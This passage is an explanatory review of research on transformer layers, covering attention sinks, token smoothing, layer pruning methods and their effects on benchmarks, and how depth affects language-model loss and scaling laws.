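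Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks keep models from mixing too much, and that larger models and longer texts should need more of them. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads that give the first token more than 80% of their attention on average rises from 46% in the 8B model to 73% in the 70B and 78% in the 405B. When they trained models of about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths, sinks barely formed at 128 tokens and became much more common with longer texts.

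To test the protection directly, they changed one word of a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread to other tokens. The change spread much further when they removed the special start token that normally serves as the sink. But removing that token can break a model in other ways. In one of their own small models, which always had the token in training, the loss jumped from 2.69 to 7.56 without it, so the Gemma result is weaker evidence than the comparison of text lengths.

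A head could also avoid mixing by having each token attend only to itself. Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) call this a diagonal pattern in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*. The token still receives an update, but one computed from its own state, much as in a feed-forward sublayer. Heads with at least 40% of their attention on the diagonal make up 6% of heads in GPT-2 Medium, 9.5% in Gemma 7B and 0.6% in Llama 3.1-8B. In Llama, they are still more than a tenth of the heads that aren't sinks, which implies that over 94% of its heads are sinks at the same 40% threshold. Barbero and colleagues found 46% because they used a stricter threshold.

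Súkeník and colleagues also proved that denser attention can make tokens more or less alike, depending on the head's value and output weights. If these weights strengthen what is distinctive about each token, spreading attention over many tokens loses that benefit and raises similarity. If they counteract it strongly enough, denser attention lowers similarity, because a token attending only to itself would erase more of its own distinctive part. In Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, GPT-2 XL and Mistral 7B, roughly half the heads met the first condition and few met the second. In Llama, the weights alone made tokens less alike, but the attention pattern more than cancelled this. Replacing the pattern with uniform attention raised similarity considerably further. However, the measurements scale each head's output up to the size of the hidden state, so they show the direction of the effect better than its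 size in a real layer.

If both patterns prevent mixing, the preference for sinks needs another explanation. Súkeník and colleagues suggest that training favours sinks because it penalises large weights, and a diagonal pattern needs larger ones. A sink needs only one rule, that every token attends to the first, while a diagonal pattern has to match every token with itself. In the simplest case, with 1,024 unrelated tokens, the penalty for the diagonal pattern is 32 times that for the sink, and the ratio grows as the square root of the number of tokens. That could also explain why sinks become more common as texts get longer. They may be common mainly because they switch off a head that has nothing to add while keeping the penalty low, with less smoothing as a side effect.

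An idle head also makes its layer's update smaller, which tends to raise the similarity between layers. Like dilution, an idle head can therefore make a layer look unimportant while helping to keep tokens distinct.

### When alike tokens help

More token similarity can even improve a model. In *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*, Zhang and Papyan (2026) replaced the attention matrix A with I − A in some heads, so that these heads compute the difference between a token and its attention-weighted average. The learned weights determine whether a head adds this difference, which pushes tokens apart, or subtracts it, which pulls them together.

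In image classifiers, the tokens of an image became more alike as the number of these heads increased, and accuracy improved:

| Task | Standard heads | Best result with Laplacian heads | All heads Laplacian |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 accuracy | 75.12% | 77.04% (12 of 12 heads) | 77.04% |
| ImageNet accuracy | 81.45% | 82.73% (3 of 12 heads) | 82.32% |
| Labelling regions of a scene (ADE20K score) | 30.27 | 32.11 (3 of 6 heads) | 30.04 |
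| Language model, 1.45 billion parameters (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.6850 | 0.6790 (15 of 15 heads) | 0.6790 |

It makes sense that smoothing helps an image classifier, since all patches of a picture share one label. Labelling regions requires the patches to stay distinct, and the benefit disappeared on that task when every head was Laplacian. The language result is more surprising, because neighbouring tokens usually need different predictions. Smoothing was milder for language, where the states of a text varied in fewer directions. Tokens with the same next word moved closer together relative to the distance between groups, which should make the next word easier to predict.

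Smoothing itself may not have caused the gains in these experiments, because the new heads also give the model a direct way to control the differences between tokens, which might help on its own. On ImageNet, the best model had only three of the new heads per layer, although adding more produced more smoothing.

*Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) found that fine-tuning a text encoder to summarise a whole text as one vector tends to make the token states within each text more alike, particularly in the later layers. Such encoders often produce the vector by averaging all their final token states, and the average loses less information when those states are close together.

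## Testing whether similar layers can be removed

Similarity measurements can only suggest that a layer is unimportant. The direct test is to delete the layer and measure how much worse the model performs. The residual connection makes this easy because a layer's input and output have the same size, so the next layer can take the deleted layer's input instead.

Deleting a layer removes its update from the residual stream and also changes the input of every later layer. Gromov and colleagues reasoned that a model should still perform well after the deletion if the update is small, and that deep layers should be safer to delete because fewer layers follow them. Whether a model is judged to perform well depends on whether researchers measure its loss on ordinary text or its accuracy on a set of questions, whether they delete one layer or half the network, and whether they retrain the shortened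 model before testing it.

### Cutting a quarter to a half of the layers

Men and colleagues turned Block Influence into a rule for pruning, which means removing parts of a trained network. Their method, ShortGPT, has three steps:

1. Run the model on sample text, in this case from a collection of books, and save the hidden states.
2. Compute the Block Influence of every layer.
3. Delete the layers with the lowest scores, all at once.

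They deleted nine layers from the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and Baichuan-2 and ten from the 13-billion versions, about a quarter of each model. The rule scores each layer separately, yet in all four models the deleted layers formed one unbroken run near the end, such as layers 21 to 29 of the 32 in Llama-2-7B. These are the scores for the Llama models without retraining:

| Test | Llama-2-7B, full | Llama-2-7B, cut | Llama-2-13B, full | Llama-2-13B, cut |
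|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 45.4 | 44.0 | 55.0 | 54.7 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 71.3 | 53.0 | 74.8 | 66.6 |
| XSum (writing a one-sentence summary) | 19.4 | 0.7 | 23.5 | 17.6 |
| Average of 13 tests | 47.8 | 41.2 | 55.1 | 50.5 |

The cut models kept 86% and 92% of the average score, but this average overstates how much ability they kept. On a Chinese inference test with three possible answers, the 7B model scored 33.0 both before and after the cut. That is no better than guessing, yet it counts as full retention in the average. MMLU scores also failed to reflect much of the damage. In a version of Llama-2-7B with compressed weights, deleting nine layers left the MMLU score at about 43 but raised perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8.

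Gromov and colleagues chose how many layers to delete, then deleted the block of that many consecutive layers with the smallest angular distance between its input and output. Afterwards, they "healed" the model by training it briefly on C4, keeping the original weights fixed and training only small matrices added to them.

They tried this on seven models with 32 to 80 layers. MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat as they deleted more layers, then fell abruptly to about 25%, the score for guessing:

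| Model family | Share of layers deleted when MMLU collapsed |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 45–55% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen (first generation) | 20% |

Layer similarity became famous in large part because a 70-billion-parameter model could lose almost half its layers and still answer the exam questions in MMLU. After healing, however, the model's loss on C4 rose slowly and steadily as the cuts got larger, with no jump at the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. The deleted layers had therefore been helping to predict text, even where removing them didn't change MMLU accuracy.

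### A tiny change that decides the answer

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, proved that similarity can fail completely as a guide to which layers matter. For any set of distinct labeled inputs and any Block Influence score above zero, however small, there is a Transformer that labels every input correctly and whose lowest-scoring layer has exactly that score. Removing that layer makes the Transformer label every input wrongly.

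A simplified version of the proof uses hidden states of three numbers each. The model predicts class 1, the correct class, if the first number is larger than the second, and class 2 if it is smaller.

| Step | Hidden state afterwards | Block Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 1, 0) | |
| Layer 1 adds 10 to the third number | (0, 1, 10) | 0.90 |
| Layer 2 adds 1 to the first number | (1, 1, 10) | 0.005 |
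| Layer 3 adds ten times the first number to itself and takes 10 from the third | (11, 1, 0) | 0.89 |

Layer 2 barely changes the state's direction, but layer 3 amplifies what layer 2 adds. Without layer 2, the first number is still 0 at layer 3's input, so the final state is (0, 1, 0) and the model predicts class 2. Using 100 instead of 10 lowers layer 2's score to 0.00005, but the layer is just as necessary. The other two layers get high scores mainly by changing the third number, which doesn't affect the answer.

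Hinostroza and colleagues set these weights by hand, so the proof shows that this can happen but not how often. They also tested trained models by removing single layers from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo and measuring accuracy on ten tasks. They left out the first two and last two layers, which are clearly important, and compared the remaining 28 layers' similarity scores with the change in accuracy. The correlation was −0.46 for Pythia, −0.23 for Mistral and −0.15 for OLMo. A negative correlation is expected, since accuracy should fall more when a layer with a higher score is removed. But squaring these values shows that the score accounts for only about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation in accuracy change.

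The score also put layers in the wrong order. It gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases, but this counts placing a layer fifth instead of sixth as an error, and a random order of 28 layers would be wrong 96.4% of the time. The more telling result is that the score made errors the researchers considered substantial in 53.6% of all cases.

Leaving out the layers at either end of the network probably lowers the correlations, because high scores there often do mark important layers. The score therefore seems useful for distinguishing the end layers from the middle ones, but not for ranking the middle layers by importance, and the middle is where engineers look for layers to delete.

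Layer 16 of OLMo is the clearest case where similarity fails to predict a layer's importance. Its similarity score ranks it among the less important layers, but removing it reduced accuracy above chance by an average of 66% across the ten tasks. With a loss of that size, a model that scored 65% on four-choice questions would drop to about 39%. On the harder of two sets of school science questions, OLMo dropped to chance.

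No fixed score per layer could have predicted all the results, because a layer's importance depended on the task. Removing layer 14 of OLMo lowered its result on a maths task by about 41% and on a coding task by about 1%. Removing layer 23 of Mistral improved the maths result by about 25% and lowered the coding result by about 6%. The similarity scores hardly varied between tasks.

### Choosing layers by accuracy, and retraining

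Hinostroza and colleagues also pruned models by accuracy. They removed the layer whose loss did the least harm on sample questions, tested all the remaining layers again, and repeated this until a quarter of the model was gone. When they did this separately for each of eight tests on LLaMA-3-8B, the average score was 67.5, compared with 59.5 when layers were chosen by similarity and 70.0 for the full model. Pruning by accuracy has an advantage here because it uses correct answers to training questions from the same test, which the similarity score doesn't use. It also took 4.6 hours on average, compared with 9 minutes for similarity. When the researchers instead chose layers by accuracy on C4 text and then ran all eight tests, the average was only 50.2, well below the 60.1 for similarity.

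After some fine-tuning, the choice of layers mattered much less when a quarter of them were removed. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is a perfect result, accuracy-based pruning scored 60.5 and similarity-based pruning scored 59.6, and removing layers at random did about as well. The choice mattered again when half the layers were removed, with scores of 42.2 for accuracy-based pruning, 31.2 for similarity-based pruning and 20.5 for random removal.

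Gromov and colleagues also tried deleting the deepest layers except the last, without measuring similarity. The resulting model was close to useless before retraining, but afterward it nearly matched their main method, which uses similarity to choose layers. A good score after retraining is therefore weak evidence that similarity identifies the right layers.

### Removing several layers at once

Removing two layers together may raise the loss much more than removing each one separately would suggest. Suppose that removing layer A raises the loss by 0.05, removing layer B also raises it by 0.05, and removing both raises it by 0.30. The interaction between the layers is 0.20, the increase beyond the sum of the two individual effects. It would arise if each layer could partly compensate for the other's removal.

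Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, measured such interactions by testing about 53,000 pruned models. They divided four language models into pairs of neighbouring layers and tried removing every combination of up to six pairs, or four in the largest model. Removing any one of a few pairs, usually including the first ones, more than doubled perplexity. Among the rest, removing two nearby pairs together typically did more damage than the sum of removing each alone, and this extra damage faded as the distance between the pairs grew to roughly ten layers. It remained when they replaced a missing layer with its average update, so it comes from the lost computation and not just from a shift in the residual stream.

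As a result, when four or more pairs were removed without repair, the best ones to remove were spread out. Removing the best unbroken block instead gave a perplexity 18% to 588% higher than removing the best combination. ShortGPT's unbroken runs look like poor choices by this measure.

The researchers also tested a repair method called ReplaceMe, which fits a linear map to imitate the missing layers and merges it into the weights of the layer before them. One map can stand in for a whole run of neighbours, so the best cut with repair became a single block, or a block and one shorter run. Even then, the most similar block was usually a poor choice. The table gives perplexities on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, after removing eight layers:

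| Model | Layers | Full model | Best cut | Best cut with repair | Most similar block with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 26.5 | 73.4 | 41.7 | 75.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 32.0 | 46.7 | 38.3 | 44.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13.7 | 33.6 | 22.2 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 15.0 | 23.1 | 19.1 | 21.3 |

The "best cut" column is evidence against the idea that a quarter of the layers are idle. Even with the best choice of four pairs to remove, perplexity in Llama-3.1-8B more than doubled. Removing eight layers chosen individually might do somewhat better, since the search only removed layers in pairs.

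Hinostroza and colleagues found that layers became more important as they removed others. In Mistral, layer 17 initially had a moderate effect on the maths task, but a large one after they removed several later layers. Accuracy was 22% when they deleted the eight layers that had looked least important at the start, and 44% when they reassessed the remaining layers after each deletion.

Late layers are not always the least harmful to remove. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) describes a Pre-LN model and a modified Post-LN model in which, apart from the first layer, removing a single layer raised perplexity more the deeper that layer was.

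### Retrieval, knowledge and reasoning

In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and compared the damage across tasks. When Llama had to look up the value for a given key, removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, while removing any later layer left it nearly perfect. HellaSwag followed the same pattern with smaller losses. But on GSM8K's school maths questions, removing some middle or deep layers sharply reduced accuracy, by more than 50 points in the worst case for Qwen3-8B.

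The measured effect of removing a layer also depends on the scoring method. Song and colleagues scored MMLU in two main ways. When they only compared the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers, the early layers alone were important. When the model had to write its answer, removing middle and deep layers also did substantial damage.

Having a model write out its answer doesn't always reveal the damage from deleting layers, though. Gromov and colleagues had Llama-2-70B write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, and accuracy again stayed fairly flat as they deleted layers. But GSM8K and HellaSwag scores fell as soon as they deleted any layers, and they concluded that deep layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge. Some of that fall came from choosing layers by similarity. When Hinostroza and colleagues chose layers by accuracy instead in LLaMA-3-8B,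 HellaSwag accuracy stayed above 75% with 22% of the layers gone, but GSM8K accuracy stayed close to its original level only until about two layers were gone.

Men and colleagues suspected that pruned models do badly at writing because errors accumulate. A slight drop in accuracy at each step can then cause failure over a long output. If a model has a 99.9% chance of getting each step right, it has a 37% chance of getting all of 1,000 steps right. At 99.7% per step, that chance falls to 5%, although the difference on a question that takes one step would be only 0.2 percentage points.

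Long reasoning breaks down quickly when layers are removed. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, used ShortGPT to prune Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, was near zero once 10% of the layers were removed, while accuracy on MMLU declined only gradually. With two or three layers removed, extra thinking no longer helped much. A related model often got stuck repeating the same deduction after a single layer was removed. Fine-tuning on 10,000 worked solutions recovered some accuracy but did not restore the benefit of longer thinking.

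But accumulated errors can't be the whole explanation. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) gave 200 simple sums, such as (7 + 5) − 6, to Llama-3.1-8B and checked only the first token of each answer. Removing a layer near the middle still caused many mistakes, so the model had lost some of its ability to calculate.

Shrestha and colleagues then tried to repair pruned models by training them on answers that the full models had written. With a quarter of its layers gone, Llama regained about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks that required writing. They also retrained all the weights of pruned models on GSM8K's own training questions:

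| Model | Full model | Pruned | Pruned and retrained (best score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |

The training runs were modest, and the researchers don't rule out full recovery. But a model that keeps its MMLU score after pruning may have lost most of its ability to do school maths.

### Protein models

Late layers also tend to matter less in protein language models, which are Transformers trained on sequences of amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) rather than human language. Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, studied 26 of these models from seven families. In most families, skipping a late layer had little effect on the layers after it, and in many, this pattern was clearer in larger models.

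They also took predictions directly from intermediate layers, which amounts to deleting every layer above. The task was to predict the effects of mutations measured in 217 sets of laboratory experiments. In ESM2, a widely used family of protein language models, versions with 650 million or more parameters did well by the middle of the network and improved less and less after that. Smaller versions kept improving fairly steadily to the last layer.

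ESM3, which also learns from the three-dimensional structure of proteins, was an exception. Its predictions barely improved until after the first 60% of its layers. In those early layers, the hidden states for a protein's sequence and for its structure were very similar. The researchers suggest that the early layers mainly bring the two kinds of input into a common form. If so, the later layers may rely on that common form, and the small improvement over the early layers doesn't mean that those layers can be removed.

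### From a removable layer to a shallower model

A layer may be useful even if a model does well on a test without it. The remaining layers may compensate for its removal, as the interactions between neighbouring layers suggest, or the test may not depend on what the layer does. If two layers can do the same job, each will look dispensable when removed alone, and the loss will show only when both are removed.

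It is a further step to conclude that a shallower model would have done as well from the start. The layers that survive a cut learned alongside the deleted ones, and a new model would have to learn without them. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, tested how much that inheritance is worth. They trained a 32-layer model with the design of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens, deleted 16 layers, and retrained the rest on another 50 billion. They also trained 16-layer models of the same shape from scratch. For comparison, they did the same with models that kept all 32 layers but had narrower ones. Both shapes have about 4.5 billion parameters. The figures are average accuracies on eight tests:

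| Shape | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | Cut from the large model, then retrained | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, full width | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| 32 layers, narrower | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |

With 50 billion tokens of training after the cut, the 16-layer model that inherited its weights did clearly better than one trained from scratch, so the larger model's training helped. But a 16-layer model trained from scratch on all 250 billion tokens did even better, which suggests that the inherited weights mainly gave the smaller model a head start. Neither result shows that the 16 deleted layers were unnecessary, because that would require a comparison with the full 32-layer model.

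The two rows come closer to testing depth itself, since they compare models of equal size trained from scratch on the same text. After 50 billion tokens, the 16-layer model was slightly ahead. After 250 billion, the 32-layer model led by 1.3 points. Perplexity on WikiText-2 also favoured the 16-layer model at first (10.77 against 11.17) and the 32-layer model later (8.69 against 9.01). The gaps are small, but they suggest that the extra layers became useful only with longer training.

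## What a deeper model does with its extra layers

An 80-layer model could use its extra layers to carry out longer chains of steps than a 32-layer model, with each layer building on earlier results, or to do much the same work in smaller steps. In either case, neighbouring layers might look alike and the loss might fall. To tell the two apart, researchers have tested what later layers use from earlier ones and compared models of different depth.

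### What later layers take from earlier ones

Csordás and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 70B on school maths problems, first normally and then with one layer skipped, and measured how much each later layer's update changed. A layer that builds on the skipped one should produce a very different update without it. They took the largest change across all tokens and prompts, since a layer might matter only in rare cases.

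Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed later layers' updates a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. Both affected the model's predictions about equally. So the late layers contribute to the prediction, but mostly independently of each other.

A second version of the test skipped the layer only up to a chosen token and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Attention lets those later tokens use results from earlier ones, so a layer that computed a reusable intermediate result should affect them. Layers in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few near the top. Some decline with depth is expected, because a later layer has fewer attention sublayers above it to carry its results to other tokens. But a layer just past the middle of this model still has almost 40 above it, so that can't explain a sharp drop there.

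The team also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output weights to an intermediate hidden state to see what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. From around the middle of the network, these early predictions quickly approached the final one. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines the next-token probabilities. That would explain why deleting late layers can raise the loss while leaving multiple-choice scores intact, since the loss depends on the exact probabilities and a multiple-choice score depends only on which answer gets the highest probability.

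Qwen 3 32B is an exception. Its early layers hardly use each other's results from previous tokens. It starts combining information across tokens around layer 40 of 64, and from then on nearly all the earlier computation matters.

### Whether harder problems use more layers

If a model solves a problem in stages, it should use its later layers more on longer problems. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, which is the average layer number weighted by how much each layer affects later tokens. They used competition maths problems graded by difficulty and questions that require chaining a known number of facts, with 20 examples at each level. The score did not rise with the difficulty of the maths problems or the number of facts to be chained.

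Another experiment replaced a single token's hidden state with an uninformative average, one layer at a time, to find the last layer at which that token still affected the output. If a model worked through a sum in order, the numbers for the last step would matter until a later layer than those for the first. In Llama, all the numbers stopped mattering at about the same layer, near the middle of the network.

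Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied these methods to the Qwen2.5 family. One of their measures of effective depth is the layer at which updates switch from pointing against the hidden state to pointing along it. For the models tuned to follow instructions, the switch came at these layers:

| Model | Layers | HellaSwag (everyday text) | GSM8K (school maths) | AIME24 (competition maths) |
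|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 16 | 20 | 19 |
| 7B | 28 | 17 | 20 | 18 |
| 14B | 48 | 27 | 32 | 30 |
| 32B | 64 | 43 | 46 | 43 |

The 1.5B and 7B models have the same number of layers and switch at almost the same point, despite the large difference in parameters. The deeper models switch later, but at a similar fraction of their depth. A deeper Qwen model therefore seems to have more layers in both phases, not just the first.

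Hu and colleagues also conclude that difficulty makes no real difference to where the switch happens. In all four models, it comes three to five layers later for school maths than for everyday text, but earlier again for the much harder competition problems. Training on long written-out reasoning didn't delay it either. On GSM8K, the switch came at layer 42 in the 32B reasoning model, compared with 46 in the instruction-tuned model. Reasoning models probably reason better because they write out more steps, not because they do more work per token.

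These numbers shouldn't be read as a count of useful layers. Two other measures in the same study, both based on the logit lens, put the effective depth of the instruction-tuned models at 79–97% of the network rather than 58–75%. On GSM8K, one of them put the effective depth of a 28-layer reasoning model at layer 1. The researchers call the measures somewhat unstable.

Averaging over a whole answer may also hide the effect, because most tokens in the solution to a hard problem are easy to predict. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* avoids this with short family stories that end in a one-word answer. In a two-step story, Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth. The model has to supply the word "daughter" to state how Elizabeth is related to Michael. Longer stories chain up to ten relationships.

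Several of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, did use their depth differently for short and long stories. With the logit lens, correct answers appeared several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. The researchers also copied single hidden states from one version of a story into another to trace where information went. In longer stories, models generally started passing relationships to later tokens at an earlier layer, so more layers took part.

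When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia on the stories, the pattern became clearer, and the models took more layers to reach answers for longer stories. But they also lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. When the researchers trained only small additions to the attention weights, the models kept their language ability and handled longer stories, but they reached answers at about the same layer regardless of story length. The need to handle all kinds of text may limit how many layers a model can use for one problem.

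Csordás and colleagues found a similar contrast in arithmetic. Small Transformers trained from scratch on sums used more layers for later steps, while fine-tuning a Llama model on similar problems barely changed its behaviour. This evidence is only suggestive because they inspected just a handful of examples. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) also suggests that training affects how models use depth, since models that gained layers partway through training depended more on their later layers than ordinary models did.

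### Comparing a shallow model with a deep one

A more direct test is to look for computation in a deep model that a shallow one lacks. Csordás and colleagues compared the 28-layer Qwen2.5 1.5B with the 48-layer 14B model. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the large model's hidden states from the small model's. If the large model's extra layers computed something new, no layer of the small model should predict their states well.

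The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth. For example, a layer halfway through the small model best predicted a layer halfway through the large one. The researchers interpret the large model as a stretched-out version of the small one.

The diagonal is good evidence that both models go through similar stages in the same order. It is weaker evidence that the large model adds nothing, because it would also appear if the large model did some new work at every stage. Like CKA, the error measure would barely reflect an important new feature if that feature had little variance. The 14B model has about nine times the parameters of the smaller model but fewer than twice the layers, so it must also be much wider, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth. The team tested only one pair of models because training the maps took 80 GPU-days.

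The same study found that among 132 base models on a public leaderboard, deeper models scored higher. The relationship remained strong after accounting for the widths of the hidden state and the feed-forward sublayers. But the regression didn't include the amount of training text, which could explain part of the difference in scores.

### Three ways to use many layers

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* sets out three hypotheses about what layers do, each with its own predictions for a model with L layers:

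| | Building up abstractions | Following a smooth path | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a layer adds | A higher-level feature built from earlier ones | A small step along a curve | A rough estimate of the whole change, scaled down |
| What extra layers do | Add new stages on top | Make the steps finer | Make the average more accurate |
| Typical turn per layer | No general rule | Falls as 1/L | Falls as 1/L |
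| Successive updates | No general rule | Point in similar directions | Almost unrelated |
| Loss due to limited depth | Depends on the data | Falls as 1/L³ after full training | Falls as 1/L |

For most layers and most tokens, the paper rejects the hypothesis that layers build up abstractions. If they did, simple tokens should stop changing early, and the early layers of a deep model should resemble those of a shallow one. But hardly any tokens stopped changing early in the Pythia-410m measurements. Across Pythia models of different depth, the first and last layers turn the state by similarly large angles, while the layers between them turn it less in deeper models.

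The average turn in those middle layers falls roughly as 1/L, which is faster than addition alone would produce. If the updates were all the same size and at right angles to each other, layer l would turn the state by about 1/√l radians however many layers followed, so the average over a model would fall only as 1/√L. Going from 12 to 24 layers would then reduce the average from about 25 degrees to 19, while a 1/L rule would halve it. The layers in deeper Pythia models therefore make smaller relative changes than a longer sum alone would explain. But deeper Pythia models are mostly wider as well, so the trend may not come from depth alone.

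If the middle layers change the state by the same total amount whatever the model's depth, steps this small can't all point in unrelated directions. With steps proportional to 1/L in unrelated directions, 48 layers would move the state only 71% as far as 24 layers would. With a slight common direction, such as a cosine of 0.1 between every pair of updates, they would move it 93% as far. Averaging requires this kind of overlap, because all layers estimate the same change and differ mainly in their errors.

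Both remaining hypotheses predict the 1/L fall, so the paper uses the angle between successive updates to distinguish them. In Pythia this angle is large, which favours averaging, but it is hard to tell from the Pythia result alone how large the angle must be to support that hypothesis, so the researchers used small networks to find out.

### Training students to copy a known network

In one experiment, "student" networks with 6 to 48 layers were trained to reproduce the outputs of "teacher" networks with 128 layers. The networks had residual connections and feed-forward layers but no attention, and each hidden state had only 32 numbers. The hidden state followed a smooth path in teachers whose layers all had the same weights, and a jagged path in teachers whose layers each had their own random weights.

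A student that follows a smooth curve in L straight steps makes an error of about 1/L² at each step. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they add up to about √L × 1/L², or 1/L^1.5. Close to the best solution, the loss grows with the square of the error, so it should fall as 1/L³. A jagged path can't be followed in larger steps, so the student's layers instead average L estimates of the whole change, each contributing an error of about 1/L. These errors add up in the same way to about 1/√L, so the loss should fall as 1/L. Doubling the layers would cut the loss to an eighth on a smooth path but only to a half on a jagged one.

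The students of jagged teachers showed an exponent close to 1 throughout, while those of smooth teachers reached 3 once training had converged. The team then gave each student layer a more accurate two-part step, as in better methods for solving differential equations. This raised the exponent to about 4 for smooth teachers, although the theory predicts 5. The exponent stayed near 1 for jagged teachers, because more accurate steps help only when the path they follow is smooth.

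However, students of smooth teachers also showed an exponent near 1 when the teacher gave nearly all the probability to a few outputs. In those cases, training was so slow that it never finished. Language models often make such confident predictions too, so a loss that falls as 1/L could also come from a smooth path combined with incomplete training. The angles between successive updates are also inconclusive. They were smaller in students of smooth teachers than in students of jagged ones, but the updates were still far from parallel. Large angles in Pythia are therefore only moderate evidence for averaging, and the researchers say they can't rule out other mechanisms.

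They also leave room for a weaker form of building up abstractions, in which groups of layers have different jobs and the layers within a group average their errors. In Pythia-12B, they scrambled the words "The space needle" in a sentence about downtown Seattle, then restored one hidden state at a time to see which ones let the model recover the city's name. An earlier group of layers retrieved facts about the Space Needle, and a later group selected the city. Five smaller Pythia models couldn't produce the answer even with the sentence intact, so the Pythia evidence comes from one model and one sentence. But published results for three other models also show two groups, which take up roughly the same fractions of the network. Deeper models would then have larger groups rather than more of them, which fits the diagonal pattern in the Qwen comparison.

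### What doubling the layers buys

To measure the effect of depth on real language models, *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* uses the results of Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind project that trained hundreds of models to find the best balance between model size and training text. The paper splits the loss into four parts:

loss = a/m^α + b/L^β + c/D^γ + E

Here m is the width, L the number of layers and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains no matter how large the model is, because text is never fully predictable. Fitting the formula to 203 data points gives a width exponent α of 0.98 ± 0.08, a depth exponent β of 1.2 ± 0.3 and a data exponent γ of 0.30 ± 0.01. Its predictions differ from the actual losses by 0.4% on average, and are equally accurate on points left out of the fit.

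Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, refitted the data with α and β fixed at 1. The depth term came out as 2.98/L, the width term as 381/m and E as 1.785. For a model 2,048 numbers wide with unlimited training text, that gives:

| Layers | Depth term | Width term | Total loss | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.373 | 0.186 | 2.344 | |
| 16 | 0.186 | 0.186 | 2.157 | 0.186 |
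| 32 | 0.093 | 0.186 | 2.064 | 0.093 |
| 64 | 0.047 | 0.186 | 2.018 | 0.047 |
| 128 | 0.023 | 0.186 | 1.994 | 0.023 |

Doubling the number of layers halves only the depth term, so each doubling improves the model half as much as the one before, while the compute needed to run it roughly doubles each time.

Width has diminishing returns too, so adding layers can still be a reasonable way to enlarge a model. The 32-layer model in the table has about 1.6 billion parameters. Doubling that number by adding layers lowers the loss by 0.047, compared with 0.054 for widening the model and 0.058 for increasing both in proportion. At this size, then, adding layers that merely average out each other's errors lowers the loss almost as much as adding width.

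With both exponents at 1, the best aspect ratio is a constant, 381/(2 × 2.98), or about 64. Liu and Gore calculate that any ratio from about 20 to 180 raises the loss by less than 5% of the amount that a better model could still remove.

### How far the fit can be trusted

The depth exponent is the least certain part of the formula. Its uncertainty of 0.3 means that doubling the number of layers could shrink the depth term to between 35% and 54% of its original size. Refitting with L − 2 instead of L, on the grounds that the first and last layers serve a different function, gives 1.1 ± 0.2, and Liu and Gore get 0.97 ± 0.20 when they let the exponents vary. All three estimates are consistent with 1, but they come from the same data. Resampling the points gave an average of 1.01 with a spread of 0.02, which is hard to reconcile with the much larger error in the main fit.

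The effects of depth and width are hard to separate in the Chinchilla models, partly because the models get wider as they get deeper. Depth (L) grows roughly as width (m) to the power of 0.67, so a depth term of 1/L^1.2 behaves like about 1/m^0.8, which is hard to distinguish from a width term of 1/m^0.98. The fit also leaves out the 40 points with the highest losses, most of them from early in training, because they don't follow the same power law.

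Other model families offer little independent support for the depth term. For Pythia, Liu and Gore estimated three numbers from only six usable models. The depth term came out more than twice as large, at 7.26/L, and the best aspect ratio was 37. Farseer, a third family, keeps width and depth in exact proportion, so its results can't separate the width term from the depth term.

Even a precise exponent wouldn't show why the loss falls with depth. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that fits of this kind don't separately measure the error from limited processing. Averaging predicts a 1/L term, but other mechanisms could produce the same curve. Averaging does produce it in the small networks, though they leave out attention, learned embeddings and everything specific to language.

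### Problems that need many steps in a row

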